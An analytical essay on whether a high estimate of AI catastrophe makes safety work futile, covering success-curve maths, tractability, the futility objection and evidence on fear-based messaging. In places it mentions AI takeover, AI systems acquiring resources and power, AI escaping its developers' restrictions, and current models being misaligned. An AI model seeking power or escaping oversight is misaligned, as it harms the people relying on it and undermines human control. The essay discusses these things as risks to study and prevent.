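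Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be so short. If new technology has made the present dangerous, later technology could well make the future more so. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds them vague about how this would reduce the risk enough. If wisdom means that countries act together, a country with 5% of the world's population would care about 20 times as many people as before, and might therefore take existential risk 20 times as seriously. Thorstad thinks a high estimate of the risk requires a far bigger change.

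Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people with high estimates mostly blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Each country would also rather let the others pay for safety.

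Others hope humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that already controlled the Earth.

### Whether AI risk fits the pattern

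None of these objections addresses the most relevant version of the hypothesis, that AI itself will end the time of perils. Thorstad sets this version aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. The summary of an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, likewise criticises only arguments that don't appeal to AI.

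High estimates of AI risk seem to fit a short dangerous period better than a permanent one. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% is usually worried about one transition, when people build superintelligence for the first time. She rarely thinks that every century will carry a 90% risk, which would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving three centuries. If that transition goes well, the resulting systems might help prevent later disasters, including those caused by other AI systems.

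But success with the first superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make the next one safe. A developer could still build a dangerous system later, or somebody could use a safe one to make weapons. If humanity gets through the century because governments have stopped AI development, the danger may return when they allow it again, and the table's rows for longer periods become more relevant. One suggestion in Thorstad's footnote is that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Many definitions of p(doom) would count that as a catastrophe if humans permanently lost control to the entity.

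Reducing risk can be very valuable even if we aren't confident that the danger will be short. Replying to a related paper by Thorstad, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that advanced AI has a non-trivial chance of bringing the risk of extinction close to zero for billions of years. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible at all, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding a particular catastrophe. This makes preventing that catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites a similar argument from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

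The basic point holds without such enormous numbers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the one-century row of the table and a 90% chance to the "forever" row. One percentage point is then worth

0.1 × 10v + 0.9 × 0.1v = 1.09v

at a risk of 10%, and

0.1 × 10v + 0.9 × 0.011v = 1.01v

at a risk of 90%. A modest chance that the danger is temporary is enough to make the starting risk almost irrelevant again. Thorstad's argument therefore needs the time of perils hypothesis to be extremely improbable, and showing that the arguments for it are inconclusive doesn't establish that.

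The 10% still needs some support. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post points out that the reply has changed the case for reducing existential risk. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a vast future. The new one also includes the claim that the same technology, used well, could remove nearly all other dangers, which people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept.

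A high risk from AI also lowers the value of preventing later disasters. In a discussion begun by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the economist Philip Trammell defends the long-term value of monitoring asteroids. Another commenter replies that this case looks weaker if AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon. If there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 20 years, preventing an asteroid strike in 50 years has a tenth of the value it would otherwise have. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point doesn't lose value in this way, unless some later danger is just as likely to kill the people saved.

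How likely that is depends partly on why someone's estimate is high. If she says 90% because she thinks the first superintelligence poses an unusually hard technical problem, she can consistently expect the world to be much safer once somebody solves it. But someone who thinks governments and companies are too reckless to handle any powerful technology should expect them to be just as reckless with the next one.

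## How much effort can change the odds at different levels of difficulty

Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point may be worth as much when the risk is 90% as when it is 10%, but may be much harder in one case than in the other. The difference depends on how effort affects the chance of survival. Nobody has measured that for AI, but a simple model with easily checked assumptions gives a first answer.

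### The success curve

Suppose humanity survives if the quality of AI safety work exceeds some bar. If everyone knew the height of the bar and the quality of the work, extra research would change the odds of survival only if it took the work over the bar. But nobody knows where the bar is, so any extra effort has some chance of being what takes the work over it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains that, for this reason, the probability of success rises smoothly with effort instead of in a single jump.

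Let m be the expected quality of the work, b the best guess about the bar, and s a measure of how uncertain the gap between them is. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails, the chance of survival is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − b)/s)).

Rearranging gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (m − b)/s.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of survival, in natural logarithms instead of bits. Each unit of quality adds the same amount to it wherever the bar is, which is why some people prefer to score progress in log-odds. But the slope of the survival probability P with respect to the log-odds is P(1 − P), which is largest at even odds and close to zero when survival is very unlikely or very likely.

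The last column of the table shows the effect of work that adds 0.2 to the log-odds of survival (about 0.29 bits), which multiplies the odds by 1.22.

| Chance of survival | p(doom) | Slope, P(1 − P) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |

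The gain is slightly larger when the chance of survival starts at 10% than when it starts at 90%, because the curve gets steeper as the chance rises from 10% and flatter as it rises from 90%.

Between 10% and 90%, the slope varies by a factor of only about 2.8. Someone who raises her p(doom) from 50% to 90% should expect the same work to achieve a bit more than a third as much, which is hardly a reason to stop. If she raises it again to 99.9%, she should expect about a ninetieth of what she expected at 90%. An optimist with a p(doom) of 1% and a pessimist at 99% should both expect the work to add only about 0.2 points.

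These figures depend partly on the logistic distribution, which is convenient but has no special claim to be true. With an ordinary bell curve, the factor of 2.8 becomes about 2.3. Cotton-Barratt suggests a different rule for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to an order of magnitude, which is to treat every order of magnitude within some range as equally likely. Suppose making AI safe takes somewhere between 1,000 and 1 million person-years of work. The chance of success after z person-years is then

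log(z/1,000)/log(1,000,000/1,000),

so every doubling of the total adds ten percentage points, whether the chance so far is 10% or 80%. Cotton-Barratt offers this only as a rough approximation over a limited range. Still, all three versions agree that the level of risk makes little difference in the middle.

### What a high p(doom) leaves out

Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the first doubling of effort takes 1,000 person-years and the last takes 500,000. Each doubling is worth the same, so one more researcher achieves 1/500 as much near the end as at the beginning. How much a researcher adds can therefore depend far more on how many people already work on the problem than on how likely they are to fail.

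Tractability depends on both the slope of the success curve and how much a given amount of effort adds to the log-odds of success. A p(doom) of 90% determines only the slope, which is one reason to keep tractability separate from the level of risk. Suppose one researcher says 90% because hardly anyone has tried the obvious safety measures, and another says 90% because thousands of people have tried everything they could think of. The first expects 100 new colleagues to add 1 to the log-odds, and so should predict a gain of about 13 percentage points in the chance of success. The second expects them to add 0.01, which is a gain of less than a tenth of a point.

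*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much tractability usually varies between problems. It defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that doubling its resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare. This still leaves a 100-fold range, compared with a 2.8-fold range for the slope between 10% and 90%.

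Estimates of how much effort can reduce the risk of catastrophe are much rarer than estimates of the risk itself. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most determined of five plans and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. The odds of avoiding a takeover are therefore about 13 to 1 under the most determined plan and 1 to 3 with almost no effort, a 40-fold difference. These are one person's judgements, and no single donor or company could bring about the whole difference, but they show how much effort might change the risk, which a p(doom) figure alone does not. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on the middle of his range, including a plan in which a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power and little support from the company.

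### Not knowing how hard the problem is

A single estimate can also hide a wide spread of possible difficulties. Suppose someone thinks that there is an 85% chance that AI safety is very hard, a 10% chance that it is middling and a 5% chance that it is easy. She expects humanity to survive 1%, 50% and 99% of the time in these cases. Her overall chance of survival is

0.85 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.05 × 99% = 10.8%,

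so her p(doom) is about 89%. Work that adds 0.2 to the log-odds in every case has the following effects.

| Difficulty | Her probability | Chance of survival | Gain if true (points) | Contribution to expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 99% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Middling | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Very hard | 85% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The work raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points in total, and more than 70% of that gain comes from the middling case, which she considers unlikely. If survival is impossible in the very hard case, that share rises to 98%.

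If she ignores the spread, she can overestimate or underestimate the gain. If she put her overall 10.8% into the success curve as though it described one known difficulty, she would expect a gain of 2.1 points, three times the correct figure. If she treated her most likely case as certain, she would expect only 0.2 points, about a third of the correct figure.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), still on the company's website in July 2026, similarly plans for three levels of difficulty. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic aims its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expects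 safety research to have the most impact. In a pessimistic scenario, the company says its role is to provide evidence that the problem is unsolvable and sound the alarm.

The document gives no probabilities for the scenarios, which call for conflicting actions. Anthropic argues that it has to study the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in them, but it admits that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Taking that risk may be sensible if the problem is moderately difficult, but reckless if it is unsolvable. As a company that sells AI, Anthropic also has an obvious interest in concluding that the problem is moderately difficult.

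Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a diagram with five levels of difficulty for AI alignment: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the mathematical problem P vs NP, and impossible. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, clear evidence that alignment is as hard as Apollo would justify dramatically more funding for safety research (the Moon landings cost about $200 billion in today's money), while clear evidence that it is impossible would make an enforced pause the only rational course. Difficulty therefore affects which kind of effort is useful as well as how much it achieves. Bates says in *Dissolving AI Risk* that whether alignment turns out to be easy is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

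Current AI systems don't settle how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger writes that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that he has seen little evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo program. People can still check what today's models do, and haven't yet had to oversee a system too clever for them to follow. He worries most about training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company, because this could reward it for acquiring resources and power. Two years earlier he had given this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and he thinks the field has barely encountered it.

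One reader replied that current investment in alignment seems to be working, so people outside Anthropic should do something else. Hubinger agreed about the present but expects the problem to get harder. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Jan Leike's view that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes even the good behaviour of current models. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, reassuring results from today's models should change people's estimates less than they seem to justify.

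### When several things have to go right

The success curve assumes that survival depends on a single requirement. Survival may instead require that researchers find a way to make AI safe, that every leading company uses it, and that nobody else builds a dangerous system. If the requirements are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of meeting each one.

Suppose survival requires only that the research succeeds, which has a 50% chance, and that companies use the results, which has a 2% chance. The chance of survival is then 1%. Making the research certain to succeed would raise it only to 2%, while raising the chance that companies use the results to 50% would bring it to 25%.

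In general, if P is the overall chance of survival and Pᵢ is the chance of meeting one requirement, the slope for work on that requirement is

P(1 − Pᵢ).

When survival depends on meeting several requirements, the same gain in log-odds is worth most on the requirement least likely to be met. If one requirement has a 90% chance of being met and the other 11%, survival is about 10% likely. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds of the first raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, while adding it to those of the second raises it by 1.9. Work on the second is therefore worth about ten times as much, even though p(doom) is the same in both cases.

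The advice reverses if there are several independent ways to survive and any one of them is enough. The slope for work on one route is then

(1 − P)Pᵢ,

which is largest for the most promising route. With one route at 9% and another at 1%, survival is again about 10% likely, but now the same 0.2 is worth 1.8 points on the stronger route and 0.2 on the weaker. Before deciding where to put their effort, people need to know which of their hopes are requirements and which are alternatives.

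Holden Karnofsky is relatively hopeful in *Success without dignity*. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the danger stops growing and has no surprising insights. "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", he writes, so every improvement helps. He thinks most successful human projects look like a mess up close, and he compares partial safety measures to a bed net with holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria.

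Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before they have time to learn from systems of roughly human ability. Even human-level AI might be hard to build without it acquiring dangerous ambitions. And attackers might have such an advantage that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. Karnofsky thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right. But if any one of them would be fatal, all three have to be wrong, and three independent objections at 40% each would leave only a 22% chance of that.

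The requirements for survival are not independent. A government that takes the danger seriously could pay for research, make companies use the results and stop others from ignoring them. Progress on one requirement would then help meet the rest, so a formula that treats them as independent would understate the value of the effort.

### Dead ends and harmful work

For some problems, people know enough about what success requires to see that small efforts are useless. A comment on the 2022 tractability post gives the example of a Covid vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million was never going to supply billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Breaking a problem into parts doesn't necessarily help because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty,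 so that progress on the others means little. Researchers could publish a great deal of alignment research and still be about as far from solving the problem as when they started.

The tractability post also excludes problems that nobody knows how to attack. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". One commenter connects this to MIRI, which he says saw no promising way to attack the core of the AI problem. The lack of a promising approach is a better argument against a particular kind of research than a high p(doom), and it would still be a good argument if p(doom) were 20%.

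If a problem may be impossible but isn't known to be, Cotton-Barratt says that you should multiply the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. A 50% chance that alignment is impossible therefore halves the value of looking for a solution, which is a much smaller effect than the hundredfold differences in tractability.

Work can also lower the odds of survival. The curve is steepest in the middle, so good work helps most there and mistakes do the most harm. At 50% survival, subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds lowers the chance of survival by 5.0 percentage points. Another commenter on the tractability post cites a remark by Luke Muehlhauser that almost all the AI interventions he looks into, apparently meaning policy ones, are as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Where that is true, finding out which projects help should come before doing more of them.

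### Whether a precise estimate matters

If p(doom) is such a poor guide to what effort can achieve, perhaps people should spend less time refining it. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because the other risks seem smaller. Its author doesn't think the list of worthwhile projects would change much between 1% and 99%, and asks readers to name any they would fund at one estimate but not the other.

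Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% makes the expected value of the future ten times larger, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which makes the expected value only a tenth larger. The author says in the comments that both cuts produce a tenfold gain, which is wrong for the cut from 10% to 1%. The two cuts are still comparable, because both save nine percentage points and multiply the odds of survival by 11. On the success curve, they therefore require the same improvement in the quality of the work.

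The argument is about right between 10% and 90% for someone choosing among research projects. It is too strong near 0% and 100%, since the same work achieves 1/25 as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%. One commenter objects that people don't agree on the order of magnitude, and that the most important risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because you have to multiply a risk's importance by how much you can change it. The author accepts that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better describes what doesn't matter.

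A commenter who works on setting priorities disagrees more strongly, and would rather have widely credible estimates than billions of dollars to spend on reducing the risk. Such estimates would help set budgets and decide how long to delay a system for safety testing. They could even determine whether an action is good or bad. Suppose a company could slow down, which would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe but add two percentage points to the risk that a hostile rival builds the technology first and causes an equally bad one. Slowing down would increase the overall risk if the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, because it would remove only one point, but reduce it if the risk is 50%, because it would remove five.

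## The objection that effort is futile

On the success curve, extra effort achieves less when catastrophe is very likely, but it always achieves something. The futility objection denies this and holds that trying to prevent a very likely catastrophe is pointless. People who make this objection can mean that catastrophe is certain, that somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway, that no known plan works, or that the remaining time is better spent on private life. A good answer to one of these claims may not answer the others.

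### If catastrophe is certain

The simplest version of the objection has two premises. The first is that catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, and the second is that there is no point in trying to prevent something that will happen whatever anyone does. Together they imply that there is no point in trying to prevent catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would dispute the second. But the first requires a credence very close to 1, and 90% is well short of that. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of survival amounts to 800 million expected lives.

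Even a p(doom) of 98% doesn't establish the first premise, which is about every possible course of action and not only the likely ones. Suppose someone is 98% sure that companies will keep building more capable systems, and thinks this would certainly be fatal. She gives the remaining 2% to a halt, which she thinks would leave a 10% risk. Her p(doom) is

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 10% = 98.2%.

She is nearly certain that catastrophe will happen, but she also thinks people could avoid it nine times out of ten if they stopped. Similarly, a 90% death rate among treated patients is no reason to refuse treatment, because without it they might all die.

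Yudkowsky has described humanity's chance of survival as roughly 0%. He still dismisses as ridiculous the idea that people should therefore accept their deaths and stop fighting, since giving up wouldn't improve the odds.

### If somebody else will build it

Another version of the objection is that restraint is pointless. Its premises are that if one company or country holds back, another will build the same system about as soon, and that holding back is worthwhile only if it prevents or delays the system. Yudkowsky made a prediction similar to the first premise in 2022, when he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

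The first premise can be true of each developer without being true of all of them together, because if everyone who could build the system holds back, nobody is left to build it. Suppose there are two developers, and the risk is 50% if either goes ahead and 10% if both hold back. The first achieves nothing by stopping if the second will go ahead regardless, but lowers the risk by 40 percentage points if the second would follow. Even with a 10% chance that the second would follow, stopping lowers the expected risk by four percentage points, or 320 million expected lives.

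The first developer can also promise to stop if the second does, and to let inspectors check that it has stopped. If the second refuses, the first has lost little by offering. A high estimate may even make agreement easier if both developers believe it, because winning the race is worth little to a winner who will probably die.

The objection is stronger when there are many developers and no agreement among them. If 20 developers decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of stopping, all 20 stop only about 12% of the time. That is a good reason to doubt voluntary restraint and to look for rules that bind everyone, but it doesn't justify giving up on alignment research, which might make somebody else's system safer.

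### If no known plan works

Some people give up because nobody knows how to prevent the catastrophe. Their conclusion that effort is pointless also assumes that effort is worthwhile only when it carries out a plan people already know will work. By that standard, work on any unsolved problem would be pointless. Looking for a plan is itself a kind of effort, and the fact that nobody has one doesn't show that none exists.

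A failed search is still evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable plan exists. If the search so far had a 30% chance of finding such a plan, its failure lowers her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

If the search had a 90% chance of finding it, her estimate falls to 9%. The objection is therefore stronger the more thoroughly people have looked. Yudkowsky defends MIRI's unsuccessful work on alignment similarly. He says nobody could be sure the problem was too hard before anyone had made a serious attempt, and somebody had to try in case a serious attempt was enough.

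Preparation can also help before anybody has a plan. One alignment researcher, replying to people who might give up after reading Yudkowsky, recommends training new researchers even if there is no good line of research for them yet. Somebody may find one later, and trained researchers would be needed to develop it. This argument depends on how much time is left, since someone who expects catastrophe in three years would see no use in a five-year training programme.

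### Spending the time on private life

Someone can argue for retreating into private life without making any mistake about probabilities. She might think that catastrophe will probably come within a decade and that her work will almost certainly not prevent it. She might also think that her family and friends would gain more from her company than from her work, and that she doesn't owe the work to anyone else. She concludes that she should spend her time with them instead.

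Her premises about her own work and her family may well be true, but they would be just as true if p(doom) were 10%. In the earlier example, an average member of a group of 10,000 lowered the risk by one in a million. For a family of five, that saves five millionths of a life in expectation, whether the starting risk is 10% or 90%. If she counts only her family, she should go home in both cases. She gets to 8,000 expected lives only by counting strangers, and her estimate of the risk doesn't determine what she owes them.

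A high estimate does increase the share of her remaining life that she would be giving up. Suppose she is 30, would otherwise live for another 50 years, and expects any catastrophe to come in exactly ten years. At a 10% risk, her expected remaining life is 46 years, and five years of work would take 11% of it. At a 90% risk, it is only 14 years, and the same work would take 36%. Most people think morality demands less when helping requires a greater sacrifice, so a high estimate is a reasonable excuse for doing less. But these figures exaggerate the sacrifice, because she would probably have to work at something anyway. People also expect doctors to keep working in an epidemic, even though they may not have long to live.

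The researcher who recommends training people in advance also argues against giving up, even granting for the sake of argument that humanity will very probably fail. If everyone working on the problem quit with ten years left, nobody would be there to use an unexpected opportunity. Many useful preparations, such as gathering resources and learning skills, are the same whether the chances look good or bad. The researcher would find giving up demoralising, but warns people who are already anxious against driving themselves harder out of guilt.

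The point about missed opportunities is stronger for the whole field than for one person. If one person in a field of 10,000 leaves, the others can continue the work. But people with the highest estimates of catastrophe have the strongest reason to despair, and if they all leave, people who think the danger is small will make the decisions.

People may be able to work against a catastrophe and still have peace of mind. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum describes feeling at peace while working against one that seemed unavoidable. The writer compares this to computer games that always end in defeat but that people still play hard and enjoy, though the writer admits the comparison is imperfect because players can see that they lasted longer than last time. One reader, a parent, is motivated more by anger at the people imposing the risk. Yudkowsky's remedy for despair, "death with dignity",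 is to change what counts as success.

### Easing off at extreme estimates

The futility objection is partly right, because the same work achieves only about 1/250 as much at a p(doom) of 99.9% as at 50%. Yudkowsky cites this as a reason he works somewhat less hard. He fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and knowingly burned himself out to some degree. Once he thought the chances were far worse, he took some time partly off. Nobody can work at maximum effort forever, so he thinks it makes sense to work hardest when it achieves the most. He adds that anyone who keeps going a little longer still helps.

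Easing off when the outcome is nearly certain is a sensible way to ration energy, but a p(doom) of 90% is hardly extreme enough to justify it. By the same argument, someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% has as much reason to ease off as someone at 99.9%.

What people do instead also matters. Let P be the chance of survival. The return on work to prevent catastrophe is proportional to P(1 − P), while the expected return on savings for old age is proportional to P, because only survivors can spend them. The ratio of the two is proportional to

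P(1 − P)/P = 1 − P,

which is 0.5 when p(doom) is 50% and 0.999 when it is 99.9%. Compared with saving for old age, preventing catastrophe therefore becomes about twice as attractive. It becomes less attractive only compared with things people can enjoy before the catastrophe. An extreme estimate is a reason to take more holidays, but a bad reason to leave AI safety for a career that pays off in 30 years.

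### Whether alarming estimates paralyse people

Even if the futility objection is mistaken, publishing a high estimate might persuade people of it. Psychologists have studied a related problem with fear appeals, which are messages that emphasise a danger to make people act against it. Kim Witte's *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) introduced the influential extended parallel process model. On this theory, people who feel threatened also judge whether any response works and whether they are capable of it. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte 1995) applies the model to health and environmental risks. The model implies that "the risk is 90%, and it's too late" is about the worst thing to tell people, because it presents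 a severe threat and denies that any response would work.

The evidence for paralysis is weaker than the theory suggests. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that people could carry out the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired.

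Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and the feasibility of a response, and that measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when people had a feasible response, by 0.31 standard deviations. This design is better suited to the question, but only six studies met the criteria. The larger analysis compares messages with reassurance to messages without it, mostly from different studies that may differ in other ways. It also combines effects on behaviour with effects on attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. For messages that stressed only how severe a danger was, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so there may have been no effect.

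Later experiments don't settle the disagreement. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article didn't strengthen the roughly 370 participants' intentions to take precautions. But the article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so this was a weak test. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* found no significant benefit from adding coping advice to a threatening message, though its sample may have been too small to detect one.

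These results apply only loosely to AI. About four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples concerned health, where one person can get vaccinated or stop smoking and benefit directly. Writing to a politician about AI is just as easy, but it's much harder to believe that one letter will work. The effect was 0.43 for one-time actions and 0.21 for repeated ones, which is more encouraging for petitions than for careers. Above all, fear appeals by definition recommend a way to avoid the harm, so the finding that they don't backfire is weak evidence about the effect of telling people that catastrophe is coming whatever they do.

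A more frightening estimate does not necessarily persuade more people. Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare high with moderate levels of fear in 21 samples. The difference in persuasion was −0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. If the same holds for AI, raising the stated risk from 10% to 90% might make an already alarming message little more persuasive.

### Messages about AI

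The most direct evidence comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised the share of people who considered the existential risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, but it didn't seem to make them give up. All three articles increased support for regulation. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three weren't significant. Part of the hopeful article's advantage seems to have come from readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, as Witte's theory would predict. But the frightening article increased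 support for a six-month pause the most, and feelings of hope reduced that support. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read or talk about the risks. Johanna urges caution about the results. The experiment used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. It also measured what people said they would do, and saying so takes little effort.

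Some campaigners think existential risk is the wrong subject for a mass audience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. The study only ranked the messages against each other and had no control group, so even the lowest-ranked theme could have moved people to act. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

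Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of the theory behind this explanation and found no support for them. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, though, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the others. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so reminders of death may weaken a message somewhat without making it backfire.

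Campaigners may be able to combine present harms with future catastrophes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends discussing present harms first, then AI systems that have already escaped their developers' restrictions, and future catastrophes last. These were focus groups, so they can suggest what to test but can't show that the order changes behaviour.

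People also seem able to hear about a very high risk without losing interest in preventing it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed afterwards that reducing it should be a global priority. They had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and agreeing that something should be a priority isn't the same as acting on it. The word "unimpeded" also implies that the risk could be reduced, so the survey didn't test how people respond when they think catastrophe is unavoidable.

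Little evidence suggests that warnings about extinction exhaust people's concern. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained aware of AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to the University of Zurich. Their three experiments had 10,800 participants, according to Neuroscience News, but tested what people pay attention to, not whether they act.

Warnings often change very little. In a study described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), forecasts that AI would transform the economy sooner made people slightly more worried, but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read material on AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change could have been due to chance.

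Climate change shows that belief in a danger isn't enough either. About 72% of Americans believe that the climate is changing, according to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, yet many of them fail to act. Fatalism could explain this, but so could cost, habit or the hope that somebody else will deal with it. To tell these apart for AI, researchers would have to vary the stated risk and the available response separately, and ask people for real effort. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries that included a suitable measure of effort, a tedious number-screening task that participants could choose to do to get trees planted.

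## Measuring progress in log-odds of survival

In a post on 1 April 2022 called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky suggests that people measure the progress of their work, or its "dignity", by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if it only takes the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Doubling a 0.1% chance, for example, could save eight million lives in expectation, but people who round to a whole percentage would see no change and may lose heart.

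### A serious proposal on April Fools' Day

Yudkowsky had used the same scale before. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in 2017, is about a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries, whose boss takes no interest in security. An investor pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. A security expert replies that the odds are a million to one against success, and tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one.

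That fivefold improvement is worth 2.3 bits, but it adds only 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success. It would have raised a 15% chance to 47%. The expert advises giving up on the company and perhaps trying to start a better one. In 2022 Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to encourage people to carry on, which is consistent because humanity has no other planet to switch to.

In a September 2021 chat that MIRI published, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the researchers present. He said he didn't know, but that they could prepare for an unknown miracle by "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he thinks most likely, and a miracle is any surprise that shows he was too pessimistic. One preparation he wanted was the ability to run large, secret AI projects staffed by trustworthy people, which he thought any miracle would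 probably require.

The 2022 post ends with the question of whether it is all an April Fools' joke, and the answer "Why, of course!" This confused some readers. A MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky did think humanity's chances were very low, and he was recommending an attitude he had found motivating. MIRI had not given up, and it didn't require its researchers to share his estimate or his attitude. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the risk between 66% and 98%.

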